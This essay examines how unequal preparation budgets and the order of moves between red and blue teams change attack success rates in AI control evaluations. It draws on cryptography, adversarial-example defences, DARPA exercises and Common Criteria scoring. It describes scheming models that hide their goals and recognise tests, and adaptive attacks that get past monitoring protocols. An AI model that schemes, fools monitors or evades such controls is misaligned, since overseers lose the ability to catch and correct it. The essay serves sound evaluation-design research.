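# How unequal preparation time between attacker and defender changes the results of AI control evaluations

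## What a control evaluation measures and what each side is given

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would hold if the model tried to defeat them. One group designs the safeguards, and another plays the part of a hostile model and tries to get something forbidden past them. The evaluators then count how often the attack succeeded, and a developer can use that rate in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The rate depends on how good the safeguards are, which is what the evaluators want to know, but also on how long each group had to prepare, how much it practised, what it knew about the other group, and which group had to reveal its strategy first.

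Engineers usually use "control" to mean keeping a running system to its intended behaviour despite disturbances, often through feedback. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the harder case of a capable AI system that may work against the controls themselves.

### The hostile model and the two teams

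The attacker in a control evaluation stands for a scheming model, which is one that pursues aims its developers do not want and hides this from them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for this behaviour, lists three conditions that make scheming possible: the model has goals its developer did not intend, it pursues them consistently across many situations, and it knows enough about its own situation, including whether somebody is testing it, to act on that knowledge. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares such a model to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks. If he covers them well enough, he looks like an honest trader with unusually good returns.

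Watching a model behave well in tests gives only limited evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. OpenAI and Apollo trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the model to hide it better or to notice tests. OpenAI also found that models recognised evaluations more often after the training, and that this recognition by itself lowered the rate of covert actions. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues were describing models that can often detect a test as a practical problem for safety testing.

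A control evaluation goes round this difficulty. The evaluators do not ask whether the model is scheming. They suppose that it is, and ask whether the safeguards would stop it from doing harm in that case. The answer is worth having even if the model turns out to be perfectly honest, much as a bank can usefully test its vault in a year when nobody plans to rob it. (The reverse holds too. A strong result is evidence about the vault and no evidence at all about the honesty of the customers.)

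The safeguards usually include a monitoring protocol, which is a fixed set of rules for watching a model's actions and responding when something looks wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines system monitoring as inspecting systems while they run to find problems with their performance or safety. A protocol also specifies who does the inspecting, what they inspect, and what they do next.

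The red team is the people or models that play the attacker, and the blue team is the people or models that design or run the defence. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the colours to American war games, in which blue teams fought enemy red teams. Computer security adopted the terms, and *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, adds a neutral White Team that referees the exercise. In AI, the term "red team" has become looser. It often means people who attack a model as users, by looking for inputs that make it produce something harmful, whereas in a control evaluation the model is the attacker.

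A threat model is an explicit description of the attacker a defence is meant to withstand, including how strong that attacker is. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), a course from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, taught students always to ask "Secure from whom and with what knowledge, skills, and tools?" A success rate is hard to use without an answer to that question.

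### Four things that can be unequal

A side's preparation budget is the time, knowledge, access and rounds of practice it has before the scored test. The order of moves also matters, meaning which side must fix its plan first and which side may see that plan and respond to it. In real exercises these factors tend to vary at the same time, so a small invented case helps to keep them separate.

A company lets an AI model maintain its software. The blue team writes a protocol for monitoring that work. The red team, playing the model, tries to get one forbidden change into the software without anyone stopping it. In the even version of the test, both teams have two weeks to prepare. Neither knows anything about the other or gets a trial run, and both hand sealed plans to the referee at the same time.

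If the red team gets four weeks while the blue team still has two, and nothing else changes, the red team can think of more attacks and discard more of them. Actual differences in time are much larger. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on AI red-teaming and found that the time people had for an exercise ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the longest exercise allowed 160 times as long as the shortest. Those exercises tested for harmful output and were not control evaluations, so the range shows only how much the time allowed can vary in a neighbouring field.

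Knowledge can differ even when preparation time does not. For example, the red team might again have two weeks but also be allowed to read the manual that the same blue team wrote for another product last year. The plans stay sealed, so the red team still cannot tell exactly what it will face, but it has a fair idea of how the blue team thinks. Evaluators sometimes give the red team far more information than this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that a red team testing defences against misuse could have full knowledge of them. Access also belongs in this category, because what a team is allowed to interact with largely determines what it can find out.

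In an example of unequal practice, the red team no longer has the manual but gets ten trial runs against a stand-in defence, with the referee reporting each outcome, while the blue team gets none. The trials use up part of the red team's two weeks, so it has no more time than before, but it learns which of its ideas were bad. Practice is the easiest part of the budget to overlook, since much of it may predate the exercise. *Red Team Methodology*, another Sandia text, warns that red teams carry knowledge and skills from each assessment into later ones, and that this learning sometimes gets in the way of answering the question an assessment was meant to answer. If the company hires the same red team before and after it changes its safeguards, the difference between the two results reflects both the change and whatever the red team learned the first time.

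In the final case, each team again has two weeks, with no manual and no trial runs, but the blue team goes first. It gives its finished plan to the red team, which can study it throughout its own two weeks. The result is what security researchers call an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after studying the particular defence it faces. Seeing the plan is a kind of knowledge, but it helps to reserve "knowledge" for what a side knows about its opponent before either plan is final and "order of moves" for seeing the final plan itself, because an evaluator can grant one without the other.

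Each of these changes could equally favour the blue team. NIST also defines a blue team as a group that examines a customer's network for weaknesses, often before a red team arrives, so that the network is as secure as possible when the attack begins. Unlike a first draft, a defence examined this way has already had a round of practice.

### The success rate as s(a, d)

The attacker's success rate is $s(a, d)$ when the attacker has preparation $a$ and the defender has preparation $d$. If the red team makes 200 scored attempts and in 20 of them completes the forbidden change without being stopped, $s(a, d)$ is 10% for those two teams' preparation budgets.

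Both $a$ and $d$ stand for whole budgets, so one can treat $a$ as a single quantity, such as days of attack time, only when the rest of the budget is fixed. Even small details belong in the budget. Feffer and colleagues found that changing only the attacker's instructions changed success rates in automated red-teaming.

A bigger budget cannot hurt a side that plays as well as it can, because it may leave the extra days or documents unused. The same reasoning covers the order of moves, and here one can prove it in a few lines. Let $x$ be a defence plan, $y$ an attack plan, and $p(x, y)$ the chance that the attack succeeds. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender replies with whatever plan does best against that attack, and the most the attacker can secure is $\max_y \min_x p(x, y)$. If the defender commits first, the attacker does the replying, and the most the defender can do is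 hold the success rate down to $\min_x \max_y p(x, y)$. A page of statistics course notes, the University of Michigan's *Minimax theorems*, gives the standard proof that

$$\max_y \min_x p(x, y) \le \min_x \max_y p(x, y).$$

For any attack $y$, let $g(y) = \min_x p(x, y)$ be its worst case, so $g(y) \le p(x, y)$ for every defence $x$. Maximising both sides over the attacker's choice of $y$ gives $\max_y g(y) \le \max_y p(x, y)$ for every $x$. This includes the $x$ that minimises the right-hand side, so $\max_y \min_x p(x, y) \le \min_x \max_y p(x, y)$.

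An attacker who sees the defence can still launch the attack it would have chosen without seeing it, and that attack does at least as well against this defence as in its worst case. Letting the attacker respond to a fixed defence may therefore raise the attacker's best result but cannot lower it.

The advantage of moving second depends on the game. A text from MIT uses penny-matching, in which two players each choose a side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides differ. That player always wins if he chooses second and always loses if he chooses first. If both choose at once, each can expect to win half the time. Similarly, if a thief picks one of two doors and a guard can watch only one, the attack's success rate can be 0%, 50% or 100% depending on the order in which they choose, even though their skills and the doors stay the same.

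The advantage of going second can also disappear. If a guard tosses a coin each night to decide which of two doors to watch, a thief can succeed only half the time, even if he knows about the coin, as long as he doesn't see how it lands. The University of Michigan notes give general conditions under which going second gives no advantage. One such case is a game like this one, in which each side has a finite list of plans and can choose among them at random. An evaluator therefore gives away less by showing the red team only the rules of a defence than by also showing it the outcome of every random choice.

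The points above concern the best possible results. A real red team that can see the defence but has only one afternoon left may not find its best attack, or anything close to it, so seeing the defence helps little if the team has no time to study it.

### One protocol, four results

The figures in this example are invented. A blue team has two versions of a monitoring protocol, the original and a revised one. Red teams of equal skill attack each version, some after one day of preparation and some after four weeks. The blue team always finishes before the red teams start, so the attackers always face a fixed defence.

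| Attack preparation | Unrevised defence | Revised defence |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10% | 3% |
| Four weeks | 60% | 25% |

A developer could report the attack success rate against "our monitoring protocol" as anything from 3% to 60% without cheating or making a mistake. There are two versions of the protocol here, but they would very likely go by the same name.

Comparisons between developers can rank the weaker defence first. Suppose one company tests the unrevised version of a protocol for a day and reports 10%, while another revises the same protocol, gives its red team four weeks, and reports 25%. The second company's defence is better against both the one-day and the four-week attacker, but its reported figure is worse because its red team had more time. Anyone who reads only the two headline figures will prefer the first company's defence.

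The table supports two answers to how much the revision helped, depending on whether the reduction is measured in percentage points or as a share of successful attacks. When the attacker has one day to prepare, the revision lowers the success rate by 7 percentage points, which is 70% of the successful attacks. When the attacker has four weeks, it lowers the rate by 35 points, or about 58% of the successful attacks. The revision therefore helps more against the better-prepared attacker in percentage points, but less as a share of successful attacks.

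A single control evaluation fills in one cell of such a table, and only roughly, because a run of failed attacks is weak evidence that no attack would succeed. A reader could not work out the 60% cell from the 10% cell above it without a second test or outside knowledge of how success rates change with preparation.

### Which budgets to choose

People who design such tests disagree about how much time and knowledge to give each side. One view is that the red team should know the defence and have more time than the blue team, so that any error in the result understates how safe the defence is. Another is that the red team's budget should match that of the attacker the developer expects. A third is that defenders should also get to prepare, respond and revise, because a defence in use changes while it is under attack.

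Most of the measured evidence that bears on these views comes from outside AI, in fields with a longer history of such tests: intrusion experiments on computer networks, military cyber testing, mock attacks on nuclear plants, and wargames. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts decades of red-teaming in computer security with its recent start in AI. It draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, the planning before the attack, in which one would expect someone to decide and record how much preparation each side gets.

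Applying this evidence to control evaluations therefore requires an argument, and that argument is good where a finding depends only on two sides preparing against each other. The order-of-moves inequality is one such finding, and it holds for thieves and software alike. The argument is weaker where a finding depends on who the attacker is. Sinha and colleagues point out that with a misaligned model the software itself is the adversary, and the closest equivalent in ordinary security is an insider. It is far from obvious that a month of work by a human red team corresponds to any particular amount of preparation by a model.

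## The view that the attacker should know the defence and have more time

People who want to favour the red team argue that overestimating the attacker is a much less serious mistake than underestimating it. If the red team is stronger than the real attacker, the developer thinks its safeguards are worse than they are and wastes some money improving them, whereas a red team that is too weak leads the developer to deploy a model behind safeguards that will fail. Proponents would rather make the red team too strong, because nobody can match it exactly to an attacker who has not appeared yet. Since extra preparation cannot hurt a red team that plays well, a success rate $s(a, d)$ measured with a generous $a$ should be an upper limit on what a less prepared attacker could achieve.

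Most of the case for this view comes from cryptography and computer security, where it is a good deal older than AI.

### Assume that the enemy knows the system

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published two papers on military ciphers. The principle now named after him is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Thousands of clerks and soldiers may learn the method, and an army needs years to replace it but can change a key overnight. Engineers use the disparaging term "security through obscurity" for the opposite policy of relying on the attacker's ignorance of the design.

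In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make it the guiding rule for testing machine-learning systems against attack that the attacker knows the defence. They let a defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot work it out. A defence that draws a fresh random number for each input can keep that number secret, provided the attacker knows how likely each number is. A defence that adds the same random numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find them by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

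A monitoring protocol divides in much the same way, like the guard's nightly coin toss in the previous section. If a human reads one in twenty of the model's changes, picked at random, the red team should know that rule but not which changes the human will read tomorrow. If a developer gets a low success rate only because nobody told the red team about the rule, the result is good for as long as the secret is. (And a protocol is a hard thing to keep from a model that works inside the company every day, among the company's own documents.)

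A defence that holds against an attacker who knows about it will also hold against one who does not, but a defence that holds against an unaware attacker may still fail against an informed one. Carlini and colleagues therefore see almost no value in testing against an unaware attacker. Carlini and Wagner had used such an attacker in a 2017 paper to show that some defences failed even against someone who did not know about them. They later regretted not making that purpose explicit and asked others to stop citing the paper in support of such tests.

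Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what the attacker knows and doesn't address time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) addressed computing time in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where they argued that it is meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, for instance to fewer than several thousand rounds of improving an attack. In their view, a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is clearly right for a difference of seconds, but less clearly right if the stronger defence takes ten years to break. Ciphers also depend on effort, since anyone could break one by trying every key, given longer than the age of the universe. The sensible reading of the rule is that a defence should not get a good result because the tester stopped early.

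### A million bugs

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson gives a different reason to worry about short tests, which is that a defender can spend far more time searching for bugs than an attacker and still lose. He imagines a program with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which would take a tester 1,000,000,000 hours to find on average. Paddy, the attacker, has a day job and can search for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and several laboratories, which together give him 10,000,000 hours a year. Brian has to find the bugs before Paddy does.

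If a tester is as likely to find a given bug in one hour as in any other, the chance of having found it after $T$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-T/M},$$

where $M$ is the mean time to discovery. When $T$ is much smaller than $M$, this is almost exactly $T/M$. Paddy's 1,000 hours give him a one-in-a-million chance at each of a million bugs, so on average he finds one a year. Anderson credits Brian with 100,000. All the bugs are equally hard to find and the two men search independently, so Paddy's bug is in effect a random draw from the million, and the chance that Brian already has it is 100,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 10%.

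Anderson's own rates are worse for Brian than the published figures, which would fit a defender with 100 million hours. Ten million hours divided by a billion is 1%, so Brian finds about 10,000 bugs in a year and has a 1% chance of having found the one Paddy found. Correcting the error strengthens Anderson's argument. Brian would need about 69 years for an even chance of having found a given bug. After the first year, the chance that Paddy holds at least one bug that Brian has missed is 62.8%, compared with 63.2% if Brian had not searched at all.

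The 1% figure depends heavily on the assumption that all bugs are equally hard to find. If half the bugs Paddy is likely to find are a thousand times easier to find than the rest, Brian will almost certainly have found those already, and his chance of having Paddy's bug rises to about 50%. The figure also assumes that the two search independently. Testers who use the same tools and read the same manuals will tend to find the same bugs, which helps Brian.

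Anderson considers other ways the attacker's advantage might be reduced. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs a hundred helpers, though Anderson thinks Paddy could get the equivalent by trading information with other attackers. A new compiler might remove half of the serious bugs at once. Or designers might make the critical part of the system small enough to search completely, but Anderson did not expect software companies to do this because it would make applications harder to write. A monitoring protocol is far smaller than Windows 2000, the program in Anderson's example, so a blue team may be better placed than Brian. How much better depends on the number of ways past the protocol, which nobody knows before the test.

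The red team in a control evaluation is in the position of Brian, the defender in Anderson's example, rather than Paddy, the attacker, because it searches so that the developer can learn of a weakness before a real attacker uses it. Suppose the developer gives the red team 1,000 hours because the real attacker will have that long. The team then has a 37% chance of finding none of the million holes in Anderson's program, which would give the developer a clean report. With 10,000 hours, the chance of a clean report drops to about one in 22,000.

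The shorter test is not biased, because the real attacker also comes away empty-handed 37% of the time. But the developer may run the evaluation only once, and then has to live with every attacker who comes afterwards. (Anderson simply assumed that further hours go on finding new bugs at this steady rate, and whether they do is an empirical matter.)

### Defences that passed their authors' own tests

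Image recognition offers a well-documented case of tests that made defences look stronger than they were. An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers published many defences against adversarial examples and commonly tested them against fixed and fairly weak attacks.

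Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's paper argued that it would hold against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven of the defences seemed strong because they made the gradient useless. The gradient is the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the classifier's error fastest, and the usual attacks follow it to find a harmful alteration. Those attacks got stuck, even though harmful alterations still existed.

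Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each defence and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, while keeping to the limits that each defence's authors had set for the attacker. They reduced one classifier's accuracy to zero. The defence's authors had reduced it only to 32.8% with their best attack, and had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible.

Researchers soon began testing their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by early 2020. They then got past all thirteen recent defences they selected from three leading conferences, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive tests.

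Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. They had chosen the thirteen beforehand and reported all the results. They also contacted each defence's developers, and all but one group, which did not reply, agreed that the attacks worked. They had set out to show that the original tests were inadequate. They did not try to push every classifier's accuracy to zero, and they allowed that some versions of the defences might still improve robustness.

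The 2020 result is more informative about preparation than the 2018 one. The researchers who built those thirteen defences knew them better than anybody and had the advantage of attacking them after they were finished, yet they missed attacks that outsiders found with ordinary tools. They presumably lacked some mixture of time, practice and the wish to succeed. Carlini and colleagues had warned a year earlier that people who have worked hard on a defence find it easy to believe in, and must completely change their frame of mind to attack it properly. One cannot separate these causes here, because the outsiders included some of the most experienced attackers in the field. Still, the case is evidence against calling a result a worst case when the red team had the full documentation but only an afternoon to use it.

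Source code, which helps an attacker understand a defence, became easier to get. Athalye and colleagues had found complete code for only four of the defences they studied, whereas Tramèr and colleagues could get it for all thirteen of theirs, either publicly or on request. Another improvement, Athalye and colleagues' list of five warning signs that a defence was merely hiding its gradients, was less reliable. They had said that the signs might not catch every case, but according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test, so a defence could pass it and still fall to a stronger or better-fitted attack.

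*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that partly automates adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had insisted nobody could automate. On 24 defences, it produced significantly stronger attacks than the standard automatic tool in ten cases and similar or stronger ones in the rest. This at least reduces the effort needed to prepare a stronger attacker.

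The pattern has continued with newer systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences for language models against well-resourced attackers who adapted to each one, and none held up.

### Three months to plan an attack

Testing against informed attackers would have little point if they always won. In 2002, the American defence research agency DARPA set a challenge to find out whether a system could be built to withstand an informed attacker. *Effective Monitoring of a Survivable Distributed Networked Information System* (Rubel, Atighetchi and colleagues, 2008) describes the task, which was to take an existing information system and show that it could survive unconstrained attack by a red team as strong as a nation state's.

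*Probabilistic Validation of Computer System Security* (Sanders, 2007) describes a system that was required to maintain all of its critical functions under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months of planning. The system also had to detect 95% of large-scale attacks within ten minutes and prevent 95% of attacks from achieving their objectives for twelve hours.

The system was a prototype of the Joint Battlespace Infosphere, which Air Force planners would use to exchange information about weather, targets and flights. About 25 people worked on it for two and a half years, at a cost of $11 million, so the blue team had about ten times as many months as the red team. DARPA favoured the attacker by asking for a very good one and letting it move second against a finished system, but gave it less time than the defender. Someone who takes "more time" to mean more than the blue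 team had would say the requirement was too lenient. But the argument about errors at the start of this section only needs the red team to have more time than the real attacker.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Joint Battlespace Infosphere (JBI) Demonstration/Validation Exercise* (2006), BBN Technologies built the prototype after winning a design competition against Boeing. There were two red teams, one from the firm Cyber Defense Agency and the other from the National Security Agency and Sandia, and a white team refereed. The organisers first held an exercise on a relatively unprotected version of the system, partly to rehearse the scoring, and connected the red team inside the network so that it would not waste time on the firewall. The main exercise compressed 72 hours of air operations into twelve. After the design phase, DARPA changed the scoring method because the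 red team might have ended the mission early under the old one. The new method counted many more exchanges of information, which gave the referees more data and a measure of partial success.

The system seems to have done well. *Making Real-time Systems Survive Malicious Attacks*, by Pal, Loyall and colleagues, reports that the system withstood "multiple hours of attacks" by sophisticated red teams who had full knowledge of it and often inside access. The inside access made the test harder than the designers had planned for, since their argument for the system, which Sanders reproduces, assumed there would be no insider threat. But Pal and colleagues worked for BBN, which built the system, and their paper gives no final score. The laboratory's report doesn't give one either, so neither document shows whether the system met the 100% and 95% targets.

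Pal (2018) reports in *Adapt, Automate or Perish* that in an earlier BBN project, a red team could shut down the undefended application immediately. With BBN's defences in place, most single attacks failed, and successful runs took about 45 minutes on average and never less than about ten. The systems and attackers were different, so the 45 minutes here and the several hours in the later project can be compared only loosely. Still, the results are some evidence that a well-funded defender can hold off an informed attacker for a useful length of time.

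Sanders was himself doubtful about getting numbers out of such exercises. He argued that red teams find real problems, but that the samples are too small to measure how secure a system is. An obvious reason for the small samples is expense. *Testing a collaborative DDoS defense in a red team/blue team exercise*, which covers another DARPA-sponsored exercise that ran from October 2002 to May 2003, describes such exercises as very expensive and therefore rare. Every extra month for the red team makes them rarer, and a developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between one long attack and several short ones.

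### The margin and its size

The main objection to this view is that a red team given enough advantages will reject every defence. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Keep telling yourself*, Ruth Duggan, who led a red team there, reports: "We found specific weaknesses in every system". If the test always ends this way, the developer could have predicted the result without running it. Worse, the test may lead the developer to reject a protocol that would have stopped every attacker it would actually face. Pal's lecture slides state the alternative standard, that no system is perfectly secure and the most one can ask for is adequate security against the threat one perceives.

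Carlini and colleagues accept part of this. An attacker with no restrictions could tamper with the classifier's internals, which would make any defence against altered pictures meaningless, so they want the defender to state what the attacker may do and the attacker to keep to it. They limit the attacker's powers but not the effort spent on the attack. A control evaluation could do the same by restricting the red team to the permissions the model would really have, while letting it take as many weeks as it likes to decide how to use them.

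Defences can still perform differently when the attacker has the advantage. Of the nine that Athalye and colleagues examined, two did not depend on hidden gradients, and one of these kept its classifier at 47% accuracy under the kind of attack that reduced others to zero. The tests used different sets of images and different limits on the attacker, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences, but the results were not uniform. Good and bad defences had looked alike under the weaker tests in the papers that proposed them.

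The strongest reply is that a safety claim needs a margin. Carlini and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. A system that fails once in a billion uses will almost always pass a million random trials, because the chance of seeing even one failure is just under 0.1%. If a powerful adversary tries to make the system fail and cannot, that is strong evidence that it won't fail by accident either. Similarly, a developer who has seen a red team fail with full knowledge of the defence and four weeks can be fairly relaxed about attackers with less knowledge and time.

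This works well when the red team fails, but much less well when it succeeds. Take the invented figures from the previous section, where the revised defence let through 3% of attacks after a day's preparation and 25% after four weeks, and suppose the developer can tolerate 5%. The four-week test rejects the defence. If the real attacker has only a day, rejecting it is a mistake, and perhaps a serious one. Someone who favours giving the red team more time will answer that the 3% is useful only if the developer knows the attacker has a day, and that with a scheming model the developer doesn't know this. I think this answer justifies some margin, but it cannot justify an unlimited one, because an upper limit of 100% on the success rate is true of every defence and so cannot help the developer judge one.

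The margin may also be smaller than it looks. Four weeks of a red team's time is an upper limit only if the team plays at least as well as the attacker would. Outsiders found stronger attacks on those thirteen image defences than the defences' own designers had, although the designers had every formal advantage. Giving the red team twice the expected attacker's time is a meaningful margin only if the developer can estimate what that attacker could do.

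## The view that the red team should match the expected attacker

People who favour calibration argue that a defence can be secure only against particular attackers, just as a lock that stops a passing thief may not stop a locksmith. They conclude that the red team should have about as much preparation as the expected attacker would have. If that attacker has preparation $a^*$, the developer needs to know $s(a^*, d)$, and a test with a much bigger preparation budget gives only an upper limit on it.

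Overestimating the attacker can make a developer choose the wrong defence, whereas the case for a stronger red team assumed that it would lead, at worst, to some unneeded improvements. Suppose a developer must choose between two protocols (the figures are invented). The first relies on a check that attackers need weeks to discover. It lets through 3% of attacks by a red team with one day to prepare, and 60% by a team with four weeks. The second relies on people reading a random sample of the model's changes, and it lets through 10% and 40%. A developer who tests only with four-week teams will choose the second protocol. If the real attacker has one day, 10% of its attacks will then get through instead of 3%.

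Defending against an attacker that cannot exist also takes effort away from other work. For example, a shopkeeper who reinforces the floor against tunnellers may have no money left for a better front door.

A developer that calibrates its red team to the expected attacker can still add a margin by assuming a somewhat stronger attacker. It has to specify that attacker's strength precisely enough for a red team to imitate. Computer security has a points system for rating an attacker's strength, and American nuclear regulators keep a written description of the attackers that every power plant must be able to withstand.

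### What an attack costs

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as chips and operating systems. Whoever writes a product's security requirements decides how strong an attacker it should withstand, and a laboratory then tests whether it does. Evaluators who follow the standard's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) score an attack on five factors and add up the points.

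Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. It scores from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months. Expertise is general skill, from a layman (0) to several experts in different fields (8). Knowledge of the target is specific information about the product, from public information (0) to information that only a few people at the developer have (11). Equipment ranges from standard (0) to several specially made tools (9).

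The remaining factor, window of opportunity, measures how much access the attacker needs and the risk that somebody notices. It can add as many as 10 points or rule the attack out. If a developer changes a key every week and the attack takes two weeks, the attack does not count.

A total of 0–9 points is Basic, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. In the methodology's example, an attacker guesses a pass number of four different digits at a terminal that allows about 60 guesses an hour. Excluding forbidden sequences such as 7654 leaves 5,026 possible numbers, so the attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman could do this within days with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, and the attack scores 1 point.

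In terms of $s(a, d)$, the score estimates the smallest budget $a$ with which the attack works against defence $d$, rather than a success rate. If evaluators find an attack that works within the assumed attacker's budget, the product fails. If the attack needs a larger budget, the product can pass with the weakness still in it, and the evaluators record a "residual" vulnerability. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators are not expected to test for vulnerabilities that only a stronger attacker could exploit.

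### Two attackers

One attack might take a proficient person two weeks and need restricted information, which a developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. Another might take an expert six months and need sensitive information, which the developer limits to particular teams. Both attackers have unlimited access and standard equipment.

| Factor | Proficient, two weeks, restricted | Expert, six months, sensitive |
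|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 17 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8 (Basic)** | **30 (Beyond High)** |

If the first attack works against a product, the product fails at all five Common Criteria levels. A product can pass at the highest level if the second attack is the easiest one known to work against it.

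The two attackers' scores differ by 22 points, and time accounts for 15 of them. Giving the first attacker six months instead of two weeks, with nothing else changed, raises the total from 8 to 23, which is rated High. With two weeks, making that attacker an expert raises the total to 11, and supplying sensitive information instead raises it to 12. Both totals are rated Enhanced-Basic. An expert with sensitive information and two weeks scores 15, which is only Moderate.

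Adding up the points assumes that an attacker can trade one factor for another at a fixed rate. Going from one month to two adds 3 points, the same as going from proficient to expert. Some of the resulting comparisons are hard to believe. An attack that takes a layman six months with public information scores 17, while one that takes several experts three weeks with restricted information scores 15, so the second counts as slightly less effort. Common Criteria's maintainers acknowledge that the values are "not mathematically proven" and let evaluators adjust them for different technologies.

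Under the points system, experts agree on how to convert a whole preparation budget into a single number. The scores are therefore useful for treating similar products alike, but they are a poor measure of how much harder a 20-point attack is than a 10-point one.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The smartcard industry uses different weights. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, separates the effort of finding an attack ("identification") from the effort of repeating it on another card ("exploitation"). The rules assume that a different attacker repeats the attack, using a script from whoever found it. Evaluators score both phases and add the scores.

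Suppose a proficient person with the script could repeat either of the two attacks above in less than a day, using standard equipment and a few cards. Repeating either attack then scores 7 points. Finding the first attack adds 8, for a total of 15, and a card vulnerable to it gets no rating. Finding the second adds 16, for a total of 23, and a card vulnerable to it is rated resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers, the second-lowest of four ratings. The general table would have let that card pass at the highest level.

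Time also matters much less here. Time and expertise each account for 3 of the 8 points by which the two identification scores differ, and knowledge accounts for the other 2. Finding the layman's six-month attack now scores 7 points and finding the experts' three-week attack scores 13, which reverses their order. Two groups of specialists thus ranked the same attacks in opposite orders because one group gave time far more weight.

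*Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), by the chair of an industry group on attacks, gives one reason for the difference. Smartcards often protect a key that many cards share, so a single theft can compromise them all, whereas many newer devices each have their own key. O'Donoghue complains that evaluators nevertheless apply the smartcard method where nobody intended it to be used. He also lists AI agents as a new topic under the time factor. For a control evaluation, the distinction between finding an attack and repeating it matters if one copy of a model could pass on what it learned to others, because then only the first copy has to search for the attack.

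The smartcard rules also count the tester's resources separately from the attacker's. ENISA suggests about three person-months for testing a new chip. If an attack would take longer, evaluators estimate the time from partial results and must justify the estimate with analysis or measurements. They may also work on special samples with some protections switched off. They then calculate the resources the attack needs with and without the samples, and normally take the lower figure. A companion document, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to hardware devices with security boxes* (2025), treats a month as 180 hours of labour and counts unattended machine time at one third.

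A developer can therefore calibrate an evaluation without restricting its red team. It can give the team full documentation and plenty of time, estimate the resources the expected attacker would have needed for each successful attack, and disregard attacks beyond that attacker's means. This settles much of the disagreement with those who want a stronger red team. The difficulty then lies in making the estimates, which people can bargain over. Under the smartcard rules, the product's developer may challenge the evaluators' figures before certification, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree.

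It is also impossible to estimate the effort an attack requires if the testers never found it. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009), himself an evaluator, contrasted laboratories' limited resources with the unlimited resources of outside attackers. He thought laboratories would struggle to compete when anyone could obtain the product, but should do better when the product stayed in a restricted setting. In AI control, the potential attacker is a model already working inside the company's restricted setting, so that exception is less reassuring for a developer.

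### Fixing the tester's days in advance

Under EN 17640, a European standard from 2022, the evaluators' time and workload are set before they start. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, the designers of a certification scheme first assess the risks in their field. They then decide what attack potential corresponds to each level of assurance, choose the evaluation tasks, and set details such as the days allowed for each task.

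Fixing the testing time removes one source of confusion when comparing companies. If two companies go through the same scheme at the same level, neither can gain by testing for less time.

In such an evaluation, though, evaluators judge whether an attacker with the stated potential could bypass or break the product's security functions, not just whether they could do so themselves in the time they had. If they fail in ten days, whether they can conclude that such an attacker would also fail depends on whether ten days was a sensible choice and on what they knew. The conclusion on a certificate can therefore go beyond what the testing alone established.

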